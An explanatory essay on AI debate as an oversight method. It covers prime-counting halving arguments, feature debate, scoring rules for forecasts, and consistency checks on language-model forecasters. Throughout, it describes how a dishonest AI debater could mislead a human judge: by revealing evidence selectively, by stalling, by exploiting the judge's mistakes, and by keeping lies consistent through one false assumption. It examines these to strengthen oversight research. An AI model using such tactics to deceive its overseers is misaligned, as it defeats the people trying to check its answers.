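The same halving settles disputes about any long calculation in which each step has exactly one correct result (so random processes need a different method). A dispute about a simulation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues apply the idea to arguments in general. Even when each step of an argument depends on the one before, a debater can state the conclusion of the first half, and the debate then needs to examine only one of the halves.

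### Seven primes up to sixteen

Counting works in the same way, and Irving and colleagues use the number of primes below some limit as their example. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims that there are seven. At each step she has to divide her count between the two halves of the disputed range, and Bob picks a half whose count is false.

| Step | Alice is defending | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
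|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have called 16 prime instead, or put the extra prime in a different half earlier. But her two counts must add up to the count she is defending, so if that count is false, at least one of the two is also false. If she had said six at the start, she could have given true counts throughout, and Bob would have had nothing to attack.

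In four steps, the judge did four small additions and tested one number for primality, instead of making sixteen checks. Doubling the range adds only one step, so counting the primes up to a million takes 20 steps.

This saves work only for the judge. Bob has to know the true counts to tell which half is false. If he guesses, he will reach 15 only once in sixteen debates, as often as he would by picking one number at random and asking Alice whether it is prime.

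### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge needs to read. In the example with primes, Alice could write out a running total for all sixteen numbers. Her total would rise from 6 at 14 to 7 at 15, and Bob would point to the line for 15. The judge would read only two totals and test one number. Bob can identify one of sixteen lines with four bits (binary digits), one bit for each step in the halving version.

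Their general method applies this idea to the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes down every intermediate value in the calculation that the judge would use to choose a winner. Bob points to a value that doesn't follow from the two it depends on. The judge reads Bob's pointer and those three values, which is about log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3 bits if the calculation has *m* steps. So for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only logarithmically with the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the method is nearly optimal. If the answer depends on every bit of a question *n* bits long, the judge has to read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, and reading at random would save very little.

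Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge has to read around 20 bits for a question of a million bits. Their formula gives a higher figure if the judge's calculation is much longer than the question, such as 43 bits for a calculation of a trillion steps. Both figures are tiny, but they don't include the effort of understanding those bits. Bob still has to find the one wrong value, and the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. The researchers list two open problems: what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, and whether language models would show the same reduction in reading.

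### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. But the theorem makes them hopeful that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle. In theory, the only limits would be the debaters' capacity and the developers' ability to train them.

The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the small question at the end. Even rare mistakes can make her decide many debates wrongly, because a liar can steer the debate towards them. Suppose that a judge can correctly classify every number up to 128 except 91, which she believes is prime. There are 31 primes in that range, but Alice claims 32 and counts 91 as the extra one. Bob picks the half containing the error seven times in a row, and the judge still decides for Alice. Alice can win this way every time, although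 the judge is wrong about only one number in 128. If the rules allowed Bob one more statement, he could point out that 91 is 7 × 13, so a longer debate can correct a mistake that somebody is able to explain.

The theorem also allows a different judge for each problem, with a procedure that fits that problem exactly. For a question about holidays or contracts, the judge is whoever is available, and nobody has written down a procedure that defines the right answer.

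The largest assumption is that Bob, the opponent, has unlimited computing power. The halving argument proves that a false claim always leads to a false step, but it relies on this assumption to ensure that Bob can find that step. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that real debaters can't play optimally. They hope that debaters close to optimal play would sometimes miss arguments but not intentionally mislead the judge, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

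Counting primes shows how large the gap can be. The fastest exact method they cite, from 1987, takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps to count the primes of up to *n* bits. For 1,000-bit numbers, this is about 2<sup>500</sup> steps, far more than any computer could carry out. A debate over the same count would need only a thousand steps and one primality test, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. If Alice's total were wildly wrong, Bob could expose it with a good approximate formula for the number of primes. If it were wrong by one, a refutation would still exist, but he would have no practical way to tell which half contained the error. An honest Alice would be in no better position, because she couldn't work out the true count.

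## Claims whose falsity has no short witness

Suppose a lamp lights only if all ten switches on its circuit are on, and all ten are on. The debaters can see the switches, but the judge can see neither the switches nor the lamp. The honest debater says the lamp is lit, and the liar says it is dark. As with the thousand features mentioned earlier, the liar's claim has no short witness of falsity unless the rules make the liar say which switch is off.

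In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey study what happens without such a rule. In their toy model, called feature debate, a world is a list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters see the whole list, and each gives an answer between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The model excludes lies about features because the opponent could point them out and the judge could check. A debater can therefore mislead only by giving a wrong answer and choosing which features to reveal.

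The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the features and revises them correctly as she sees new features, but she ignores that the debaters chose which features to show her. The debater whose answer is closer to her final estimate wins. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth when both debaters play optimally.

### Ten switches and three turns

Suppose each switch is equally likely to be on or off, so the judge starts with a 1/1,024 probability that the lamp is lit. Each debater can reveal three features. The honest debater reveals three switches that are on, while the liar reveals facts unrelated to the lamp, such as the colour of the walls. Seven switches remain unknown, so the judge ends with a probability of 1/128 (1/2<sup>7</sup>) that the lamp is lit, and the liar wins without making a false statement about any feature. If the debaters were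 free to choose their answers, both would do best to say 1/128.

Averaged over all arrangements of the switches, the judge's error is tiny, because only one arrangement in 1,024 lights the lamp. In all the others, a debater can prove that the lamp is dark by revealing one switch that is off. But some of the claims that people most want to check are unlikely and true only if every part holds, such as the claim that a long argument contains no mistake.

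Now suppose the same switches control a stairwell lamp, and flipping any one of them changes whether the lamp is on. The lamp is off when an even number of switches are on, so its state depends on what mathematicians call parity. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge gives the lamp a one-half chance of being on until she has seen all ten switches. Revealing nine doesn't help a debater, because the opponent can hold back the tenth. The judge's error is therefore one half for every arrangement of the switches, which is no worse than before the debate.

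She can do worse if she expects most switches to be off. Suppose she gives each switch a 1% chance of being on, but all ten are on. Each switch she sees reverses her opinion, because she expects the rest to be off.

| Switches shown, all of them on | Belief that the first lamp is lit | Belief that the stairwell lamp is dark, if each switch has a 50% chance of being on | The same belief, if each switch has a 1% chance of being on |
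|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 | 91% |
| 1 | 1/512 | 1/2 | 8% |
| 2 | 1/256 | 1/2 | 93% |
| 3 | 1/128 | 1/2 | 7% |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 96% |
| 9 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The stairwell lamp is dark, but after nine switches the judge is still 99% sure it is lit. If each switch had only a 1% chance of being on, as she believes, all ten would be on only once in 10<sup>20</sup> cases. Kovařík and Carey point out that this behaviour might become normal for a judge whose starting beliefs are wrong.

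Their third hard case is stalling. Suppose the dishonest debater reveals that there is a power cut in the street. The judge now thinks the lamp must be dark, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that the building has a generator. Both facts were equally unlikely, so the judge had no reason to consider either beforehand. The exchange returns her to her original view, with one turn fewer left for the switches. The liar may have several objections of this kind. An objection can also take more turns to answer than to raise, for example if the honest debater has to show separately that the generator has fuel, a charged battery and a working cable.

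How much this matters depends on the length of the debate. If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the error is zero, because either debater can reveal all of them whatever the other does. With one feature more than that, the guarantee disappears. For a stairwell lamp with *N* + 1 switches, the average error is one half. For a question that needs *N* + 1 features all to hold, the error can be 1, the largest possible. (Ordinary switches aren't quite enough for this, since a judge who has seen nine out of ten is at one half. If each switch were a dial that had to be turned all the way up, she would give the unseen dial practically no chance.)

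The relevant features include every possible objection and everything needed to answer it. Ten switches are easy to count, but nobody could list everything that might be relevant to choosing a holiday destination, so the guarantee is of little use for such questions.

### Evidence that adds up, and details that matter less and less

Feature debate works better when each feature is a separate piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question. People often treat the pros and cons of buying a car this way. The pieces have to be independent given the answer, meaning someone who already knew the answer would learn nothing about one piece from another.

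Such evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of "yes". If a piece of evidence is *a* times as likely when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no", it adds log *a* to the judge's log-odds. The order of the evidence doesn't matter. Each debater does best by revealing the strongest evidence for their side, and the same single answer is optimal for both.

That answer can still be wrong if one side has a few strong points and the other has many weak ones. Suppose the question is whether a used car is reliable, and the judge starts with even odds. Five pieces of evidence count against the car, each four times as likely if it is unreliable, and forty count in its favour, each 1.5 times as likely if it is reliable. All 45 make the odds about 10,800 to 1 that the car is reliable. If each debater can present only three, the judge ends with odds of 19 to 1 that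 it is unreliable.

Kovařík and Carey show how to limit this kind of error. If both debaters present their strongest evidence first, nothing they have left can be stronger than the last piece they showed. If the last piece from each side changed the odds by a factor of 1.1 and at most ten pieces remain, those ten can change the odds by at most a factor of 2.6. The judge can also stop once the losing side's remaining turns can't change the result. In the example with the car, however, 39 pieces remain and the last one against it changed the odds by a factor of four, so the limit is far too loose to be useful.

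The other favourable case is a question where each further detail matters less. Here each statement reveals one more binary digit of a feature's value, which halves the remaining range. If the first feature can change the answer by at most a half, the second by at most a quarter, and so on, then the error when each debater has *N* turns is at most 1/2<sup>√*N*</sup>, with the square root rounded down. This is one eighth for nine turns each, and less than a thousandth for a hundred. Either debater can guarantee this accuracy alone by revealing the most important digits first, even if the opponent stalls.

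The price of a house might work like this, since the district matters more than the garden and the garden matters more than the door handles. The lamp example doesn't, because the last switch matters as much as the first. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates fit either favourable case.

### An advantage for the last speaker

Someone running a real debate won't know which kind of question is being debated, so Kovařík and Carey propose a warning sign. If reversing the order of speakers makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. In the stairwell example where the judge's opinion keeps reversing, whoever speaks last wins. The last speaker also wins by stalling if the final statement is an objection that the opponent has no turn left to answer.

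Let the judge's final estimate be *x* if the debater who wants a high estimate speaks first, and *y* if that debater speaks second, with optimal play both times. Speaking second is never a disadvantage in feature debate, so *y* is at least as large as *x*. Every answer from *x* to *y* is then optimal to give. The truth must be at least half the interval's width away from one of its ends, so some optimal answer is wrong by at least that much.

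But a debate can fail even when speaking last gives no advantage. With the first lamp, the judge ends at 1/128, which is almost completely wrong, whoever speaks last. With the stairwell lamp and evenly balanced switches, she ends at one half in either order. A small advantage for the last speaker is therefore weak evidence that a debate is working.

A large advantage can also arise simply because the judge favours whichever side the prompt presents second. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did this when judging debates. GPT-3.5 did so whether the sides were labelled A and B, P and C, 1 and −1, or Pro and Con. These models are old, but a newer judge with the same bias would set off the warning even on a question where every argument had been answered. The preference for second speakers that Carro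 and colleagues observed in their debates between models is therefore hard to interpret. It may have come from the contested questions they used, the judge, or both.

Running every debate in both orders and averaging the results makes the contest fairer, but the average hides the warning sign unless the experimenters also report the results for each order separately.

### Holding debaters to larger claims

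In feature debate, six statements can tell the judge about at most six features. In ordinary language, a debater can say "all ten switches are on" in one turn and lose if one is off. Kovařík and Carey regard such high-level claims as critical to the success of debate, along with rules that commit debaters to what they have said. Under such rules, a liar loses by contradicting an earlier statement as well as by making a false statement that the judge can check. They leave modeling this to later work and suggest a Bayesian network, a map of how the probability of each fact depends on others, as one option, though such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use.

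This repair solves the problem of the first lamp, because the liar has to name a switch that is off and the judge can check it. The liar might try to avoid this by saying only that the lamp is "probably" dark, which was the winning answer in feature debate. But Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified, and a debater who can see all ten switches can't show that.

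The repair also works for the stairwell lamp, using the same halving as in the prime-counting example. A liar who says that an odd number of the ten switches are on has to say whether the number on in each group of five is odd or even. After at most four divisions, the debaters are arguing about a single switch.

Commitments can lead the judge to that last switch, but the judge still has to look at it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show why in their paper on how little a judge needs to read. Take two arrangements that differ in only one switch, with the lamp lit in one and dark in the other. Let one debater speak as an honest debater would in the first arrangement, and the other as an honest debater would in the second. The same debate could then happen in either arrangement, with a different debater being honest in each. A judge who never checks the switch that differs has to give the same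 verdict in both cases, and one of those verdicts is wrong.

Stalling becomes much less effective. The honest debater can claim that every problem has a solution and ask the liar to name one without a solution. If the liar names the power cut, the honest debater mentions the generator, and the liar has to say which part of it is missing. An objection that took several turns to answer now leads to one check. For this to work, the judge must enforce the rule that a debater who abandons a line of argument loses, since otherwise the liar could move on to the next objection. She must also recognise an old objection in new words. Kovařík and Carey note that software can block a repeated string of text, but somebody has to judge whether a statement rephrases an earlier one.

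Halving also works for averages over large amounts of data. If a liar overstates the average income of a million households, no single household's income disproves the claim, but about twenty rounds of halving the list narrow the dispute to one household's income. Irving and colleagues consider this a weakness because even a simple average requires a debate whose length grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

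Combining weak evidence is harder. In the car example, the honest debater could claim that the forty favourable points together multiply the odds by 11 million. An opponent who disagrees has to pick a group of points whose combined strength is overstated, and the argument narrows to a single point. This works when the points are independent, because their contributions to the log-odds then add up. Suppose instead that the points are forty reviews by people who all copied the same magazine. Each review is real and would deserve its stated weight on its own, but the total is far too high because the reviews aren't independent, and you can't see this by examining any one review.

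The opponent can win by producing the magazine article. If the reviewers instead share a slight preference for a familiar brand, the opponent may have no evidence that definite. The debaters would then have to argue about how strongly the reviews are related, and the judge would need to understand enough probability to follow them. Irving and colleagues recognise that a debater who relies on an unfamiliar method of reasoning has to convince the judge that the method is sound, and that this might be impossible.

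High-level claims don't help if the answer depends on the features in a way nobody can break into parts. They also help only a debater who knows which part is false, and a debater counting large primes has no practical way to know. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* measures how likely a guess is to succeed for different ways of combining subclaims.

### A random process with a chosen result

Halving fails if the disputed process is random, because both halves of a misleading account can be possible. Suppose a gambler tosses a fair coin 100 times, winning £1 for each head and losing £1 for each tail, and the judge asks for a typical result. A liar says that the gambler wins £100. The opponent asks for the total halfway through, and the liar says £50. The halving continues until the liar claims that the total was £73 after 73 tosses and £74 after 74. That step requires only one toss to land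 heads, which has a probability of 1/2, but the whole sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

Here the opponent can point out that there were no tails, but there may be no such easy check for a simulation of the weather or an economy. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues considered two other responses but left the problem open. The judge could include all the random numbers in the question, so that each step has only one correct result. Halving then works again, but the debaters have to predict one exact run of a process that may be chaotic, which they probably couldn't learn to do. Alternatively, the opponent could present another plausible run that ends very differently, to show that individual runs can't settle the question. But a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a run that was typical.

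Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution in their paper on doubly-efficient debate. Alice, who is describing the process, states the probability of each outcome, and she and Bob determine the outcome together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The outcome happens if the result is no greater than the probability Alice stated. As long as one of them picks at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so Alice can no longer arrange for 100 heads in a row.

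Alice can still lie about a probability. If Bob thinks she has, he stops the debate, and the judge estimates the true probability by repeating that one step many times. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews studies on caffeine and learning. When Alice excludes a study as flawed, she has to state how likely a person is to agree. If she says three quarters and Bob stops the debate, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

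A liar could instead shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice. The theorem therefore covers only processes in which shifting every probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K* × ε, for some number *K*. The amount of checking grows with the square of *K*. Even if *K* is 1, the judge must take about 20 million samples with the constants in the published procedure, although a practical version might need fewer.

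The method saves work for the judge only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. To see why, suppose the question is whether heads will outnumber tails in 10,000 tosses, and Alice says the probability of heads is 51% when it is 50%. This small lie raises the calculated chance of a majority for heads from about half to about 98%. To detect a difference of one percentage point with reasonable confidence, the judge would need around 10,000 tosses, as many as in the whole process.

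## Forecasts, counterfactuals and other claims that cannot yet be checked

If a debater says that a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the judge can test the claim by tossing the coin thousands of times. She can't test an election forecast this way, because the election hasn't happened yet and can't be rerun. In an earlier example, a liar could safely say "tails" about a coin that both debaters had seen but the judge never would. With a forecast, the debaters haven't seen the result either, so the liar has no known result to misreport.

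A debater can still misreport its own judgement. Suppose two debaters have studied the plans for a new bridge, and both think it has a 98% chance of opening by June. One says 98%, and the other lies and says 99.99%. The figures look alike, but the lie reduces the implied risk of delay from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10,000. A late opening wouldn't prove who was lying, because honest forecasters who say 98% should be wrong one time in fifty.

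The question about the bridge is a forecast, so everyone will know the answer in June. The claim that a different builder would have opened it sooner is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and nobody will ever know whether it is true. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether the bridge was worth building, because the answer depends on their values and on what they count as a drawback.

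A forecast can turn into a counterfactual when people act on it. If a debater warns that the bridge will collapse and the city keeps it closed, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can verify if the suspect is in jail. Advice often has this problem because people see only the results of the option they chose.

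### Rewarding the bigger number

Barnes and Christiano use the figures 98% and 99.99% to show why training can't simply reward wins. If the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome wins, the one who says 99.99% wins whenever the event happens, which is about 98 times in 100 cases like the bridge. The honest debater, who says 98%, wins only about twice, so training for wins would teach both debaters to exaggerate.

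Their remedy is to train debaters to maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score when it states the probability it believes. One example is the logarithmic rule, where the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| | Debater who says 98% | Debater who says 99.99% |
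|---|---|---|
| Score if the bridge opens by June | −0.0202 | −0.0001 |
| Score if it doesn't | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Expected score, if the true chance is 98% | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The honest debater's expected score is 0.98 × (−0.0202) + 0.02 × (−3.912), or about −0.098. Over 100 such questions, the liar gains about 2 points relative to the honest debater on the 98 events that happen and loses about 10.6 on the two that don't. The game stays zero-sum if each debater's reward is its own score minus its opponent's.

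Researchers who test forecasters often use another proper rule, the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the bridge example, the honest debater's expected score is 0.0196 and the liar's is 0.0200.

### Scoring without an outcome

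The judge doesn't know the outcome during the debate, so she can't calculate either score. Developers could train debaters on past questions with known answers and hope that they stay honest on new ones, but a debater that can tell which questions are new has no incentive to answer those honestly. This training isn't possible for counterfactuals, which have no known answers.

Developers could instead score debaters against the judge's final opinion, but then a debater would do best by predicting that opinion. Suppose the judge will end up 80% sure that the bridge will open on time, and scores are calculated as if 80% were the true chance. A debater who says 80% has an expected score of −0.50, and one who says 98% has an expected score of −0.80, even if 98% is right. Giving the honest figure is the best strategy only if the debate can persuade the judge of it, so the scoring rule still depends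 on honest arguments beating dishonest ones.

Even an expert may struggle to persuade the judge. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising from data, and say debate focuses on the first. In their 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues ran into trouble with a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a toy spring. Videos clearly showed what the slinky does, but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily explain why. The team decided to avoid questions like this, and said they didn't expect debate to work when a debater has evidence but no explanation. A forecaster with an excellent record but no reasons to offer is even worse off, because nobody can observe the outcome yet.

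### Refuting part of a forecast

An opponent can still challenge any claim about the past or present that the liar uses to support a forecast. If the liar says that nine of the city's last ten bridges opened on time, and only four did, the opponent can produce the records. A more careful liar would choose among true base rates (how often similar events happened before). Perhaps four in ten of the city's bridges opened on time, but eight in ten of this builder's did. The debaters then have to argue about which group is the better guide, which they can't settle by checking records.

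An opponent can also point out that a forecast doesn't fit the reasons given for it, as when a debater gives five strong reasons to expect delays and then a 90% chance of opening on time. *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) formally defines this kind of coherence between a forecaster's reasoning and forecast.

A debater's probabilities can also contradict one another. Suppose a debater gives a probability of 0.7 that the bridge opens by June, 0.5 that the ferry company closes this year if the bridge opens by then, and 0.5 that both happen. These can't all be right, whatever the facts about the bridge and the ferry company, because the probability of both must be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The judge can find the mistake with one multiplication.

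The opponent could even make a guaranteed profit by betting at the debater's own prices. She sells the debater a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if A and B both happen. She buys a half-share of a ticket that pays £1 if A happens, for 35p. She also buys a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if B follows A and refunds her 50p if A doesn't happen. She has now spent 35p more than she received.

| What happens | Ticket she sold | Half-share in A | Ticket on B if A | Her profit after the 35p |
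|---|---|---|---|---|
| No A | 0 | 0 | 50p refund | 15p |
| A and B | She pays £1 | 50p | £1 | 15p |
| A without B | 0 | 50p | 0 | 15p |

A liar can avoid this by doing the same multiplication first. Suppose it believes that A has a probability of 0.2 and that B has a probability of 0.5 if A happens, so the probability of both is 0.1. It can raise the first figure to 0.7 and the last to 0.35. The new figures are consistent and leave the opponent no guaranteed profit, but two of the three are lies. Asking about more events makes the liar do more arithmetic, but it can still derive all its answers consistently from one false assumption.

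### Testing forecasters for consistency

Fluri and colleagues developed consistency checks to find mistakes in answers that nobody can verify. They suggest that these checks might also expose lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. They wrote 1,220 variants of 380 forecasting questions and put them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table shows how often each model strongly violated a rule, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the first rule, this means that the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

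| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction (a 100-metre record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Repeating identical questions showed that randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on the wording check. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but strong violations of the second rose to 17.3%.

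The same approach works on decisions that nobody will ever be able to check. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then made each record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it on the worse record. An opponent in a debate could use such a pair of answers to show that at least one was wrong, without knowing what the suspect would have done.

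Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and measured violations by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. They counted violations at least as bad as giving a 50% chance to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, among the best reasoning models at the time, broke the rule from the bridge and ferry example on 41% of the question sets based on forecasting websites and 66% of those based on news articles.

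These models had no incentive to lie, yet their answers were inconsistent, so inconsistency is weak evidence of dishonesty. This is a problem for debate, where one exposed flaw is supposed to decide the outcome. An honest debater that answers as inconsistently as o1-mini did could lose to a dishonest one that has checked its answers for consistency.

Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones were generally more accurate, partly because more capable models tend to do better at both. Larger violations of the bridge and ferry rule went with worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so a forecaster's performance on that rule alone is a poor guide to its accuracy.

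Forcing a model to be consistent helped much less. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the opportunities for profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. They point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Such a forecaster still fails the bridge and ferry check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. They also published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, so that researchers can compare forecasters before anyone knows the answers.

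Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both accuracy and consistency by training a small language model to reconcile related forecasts from a system built on GPT-5.1. The small model was given the system's reasoning as well as its numbers. Its corrections improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Another language model, without special training for the task, removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. This suggests that a judge can learn more from the arguments behind a set of probabilities than from whether the probabilities agree.

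### Experiments with forecasts and contested claims

Recent experiments have tested whether models forecast better after reading each other's arguments. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. In groups of three, models forecast separately, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then revised their own forecasts. Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

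When the groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, all with the same background information, log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse, from 0.525 to 0.545, though this could have been chance. Giving each model different information made little difference to either result, but that information hadn't improved the models' forecasts.

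In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect from dividing up the evidence. They gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini up to 30 documents on each of 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All three copies saw the same half of the documents, and each saw a different share of the rest. After the copies exchanged reasons, their combined forecasts were right 77.9% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.178, which was 12–18% better than the scores of the best rival methods. Those methods included ordinary debate between models with identical evidence. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all three copies saw the same documents.

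The models in both experiments cooperated, and none had to defend a forecast it disbelieved, so the results don't directly test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they are discouraging for self-play, because similar forecasters with the same evidence learned little from each other.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources and answering the judge's questions. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

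| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The opponent helped mainly by protecting judges who were already right. When a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, only 49.3% of judges kept it. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. For judges with sceptical views, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods could have been due to chance.

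This modestly supports the claim. The false side still won about 30% of the debates, far more than the 10% that Barnes and colleagues were aiming for. The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Its Brier score after a debate was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying they were 50% sure. The debaters could also cite published research that had already answered these disputed claims, while a debater with an honest forecast has no such source to cite.

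### Values and definitions

Some disputes have no agreed answer because the question is unclear. Barnes and Christiano's example is whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king. Under their rules, the judge chooses the better of two answers, so she doesn't have to decide whether either is strictly true. In their experiments with people, the debaters could consult a "question-definer", who explained what the question meant without seeing the debate. This prevents a liar from changing the meaning of the question halfway through. For the bridge, the question-definer could say whether "worth building" includes the cost to the ferry company, but not how much the ferry workers' jobs matter compared with shorter journeys.

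Irving and colleagues ask whether debaters could argue people out of mistaken moral views. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring how the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three. The experiment would need an independent way to recognise bias, because measuring how often people changed their minds would not show whether they were right to do so.

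### Arguing that nobody can know

A debater who admits ignorance has to justify it to win. For example, Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice, one of two debaters, could call Bali and Alaska too different to compare with confidence. Bob, her opponent, could then name an advantage of Bali, and Alice's claim of ignorance would fail unless she could name an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't weigh against it.

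Irving and colleagues say that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that we can never know anything for certain. This is a danger with forecasts. One decisive piece of evidence would refute the claim that no evidence settles the question, but evidence about the future is rarely decisive. If one debater shows that 49 of the last 50 bridges opened on time, the other can still reply that the next one might be different, and the judge has to decide how much evidence is enough.

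Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that the system became useless. Irving and colleagues warn that developers may not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater answers confidently when it should admit ignorance and its opponent can't win by pointing this out.

Forecasts that eventually resolve provide a partial test for false modesty and overconfidence. A debater who says 50% gets a logarithmic score of −0.693 whatever happens, while one who says 98% about events that happen 98% of the time averages −0.098. A long record of such scores would reveal either failure, but counterfactuals leave no such record.

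## The claim restated as a chain of rebuttals

Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites about AI safety, have tried to state the claim in a form that covers every kind of question. They treat it as an assumption that if an argument is bad, somebody can explain to the judge why.

### From terrible worlds to bad arguments

The idea started with human values. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, asked whether a world could be terrible by human standards in a way that nobody could explain to a person. He thought a full description might be impossible, because people can take in only a limited amount of information, and even less without their values changing. But a trustworthy AI could at least say which value the world violates and how it worked out that people hold that value. Because our values come from us, Armstrong found it "almost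 definitionally impossible" for something to violate them in a way that nobody could summarise.

For debate, this would mean that every terrible proposal has a flaw small enough to point at and simple enough for a person to understand. The hypothesis doesn't cover an opponent who can't find the flaw, or a liar who explains it away, because Armstrong assumes an honest and capable explainer. He doubted that anyone could build one, and thought that doing so would probably mean the main problem of AI safety was already solved. His argument also applies only to violations of human values, so it gives no reason to expect a short explanation of why a count of prime numbers is wrong.

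Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) tries to do without the trustworthy explainer. An AI rewarded for objecting to proposals would learn to make convincing-sounding objections to good and bad proposals alike. Demski therefore assumes that bad objections have rebuttals too (he calls them "defeaters"), as do bad replies to good objections, and so on at every level. His reason, similar to Armstrong's, is that it is hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad if nobody could ever explain why.

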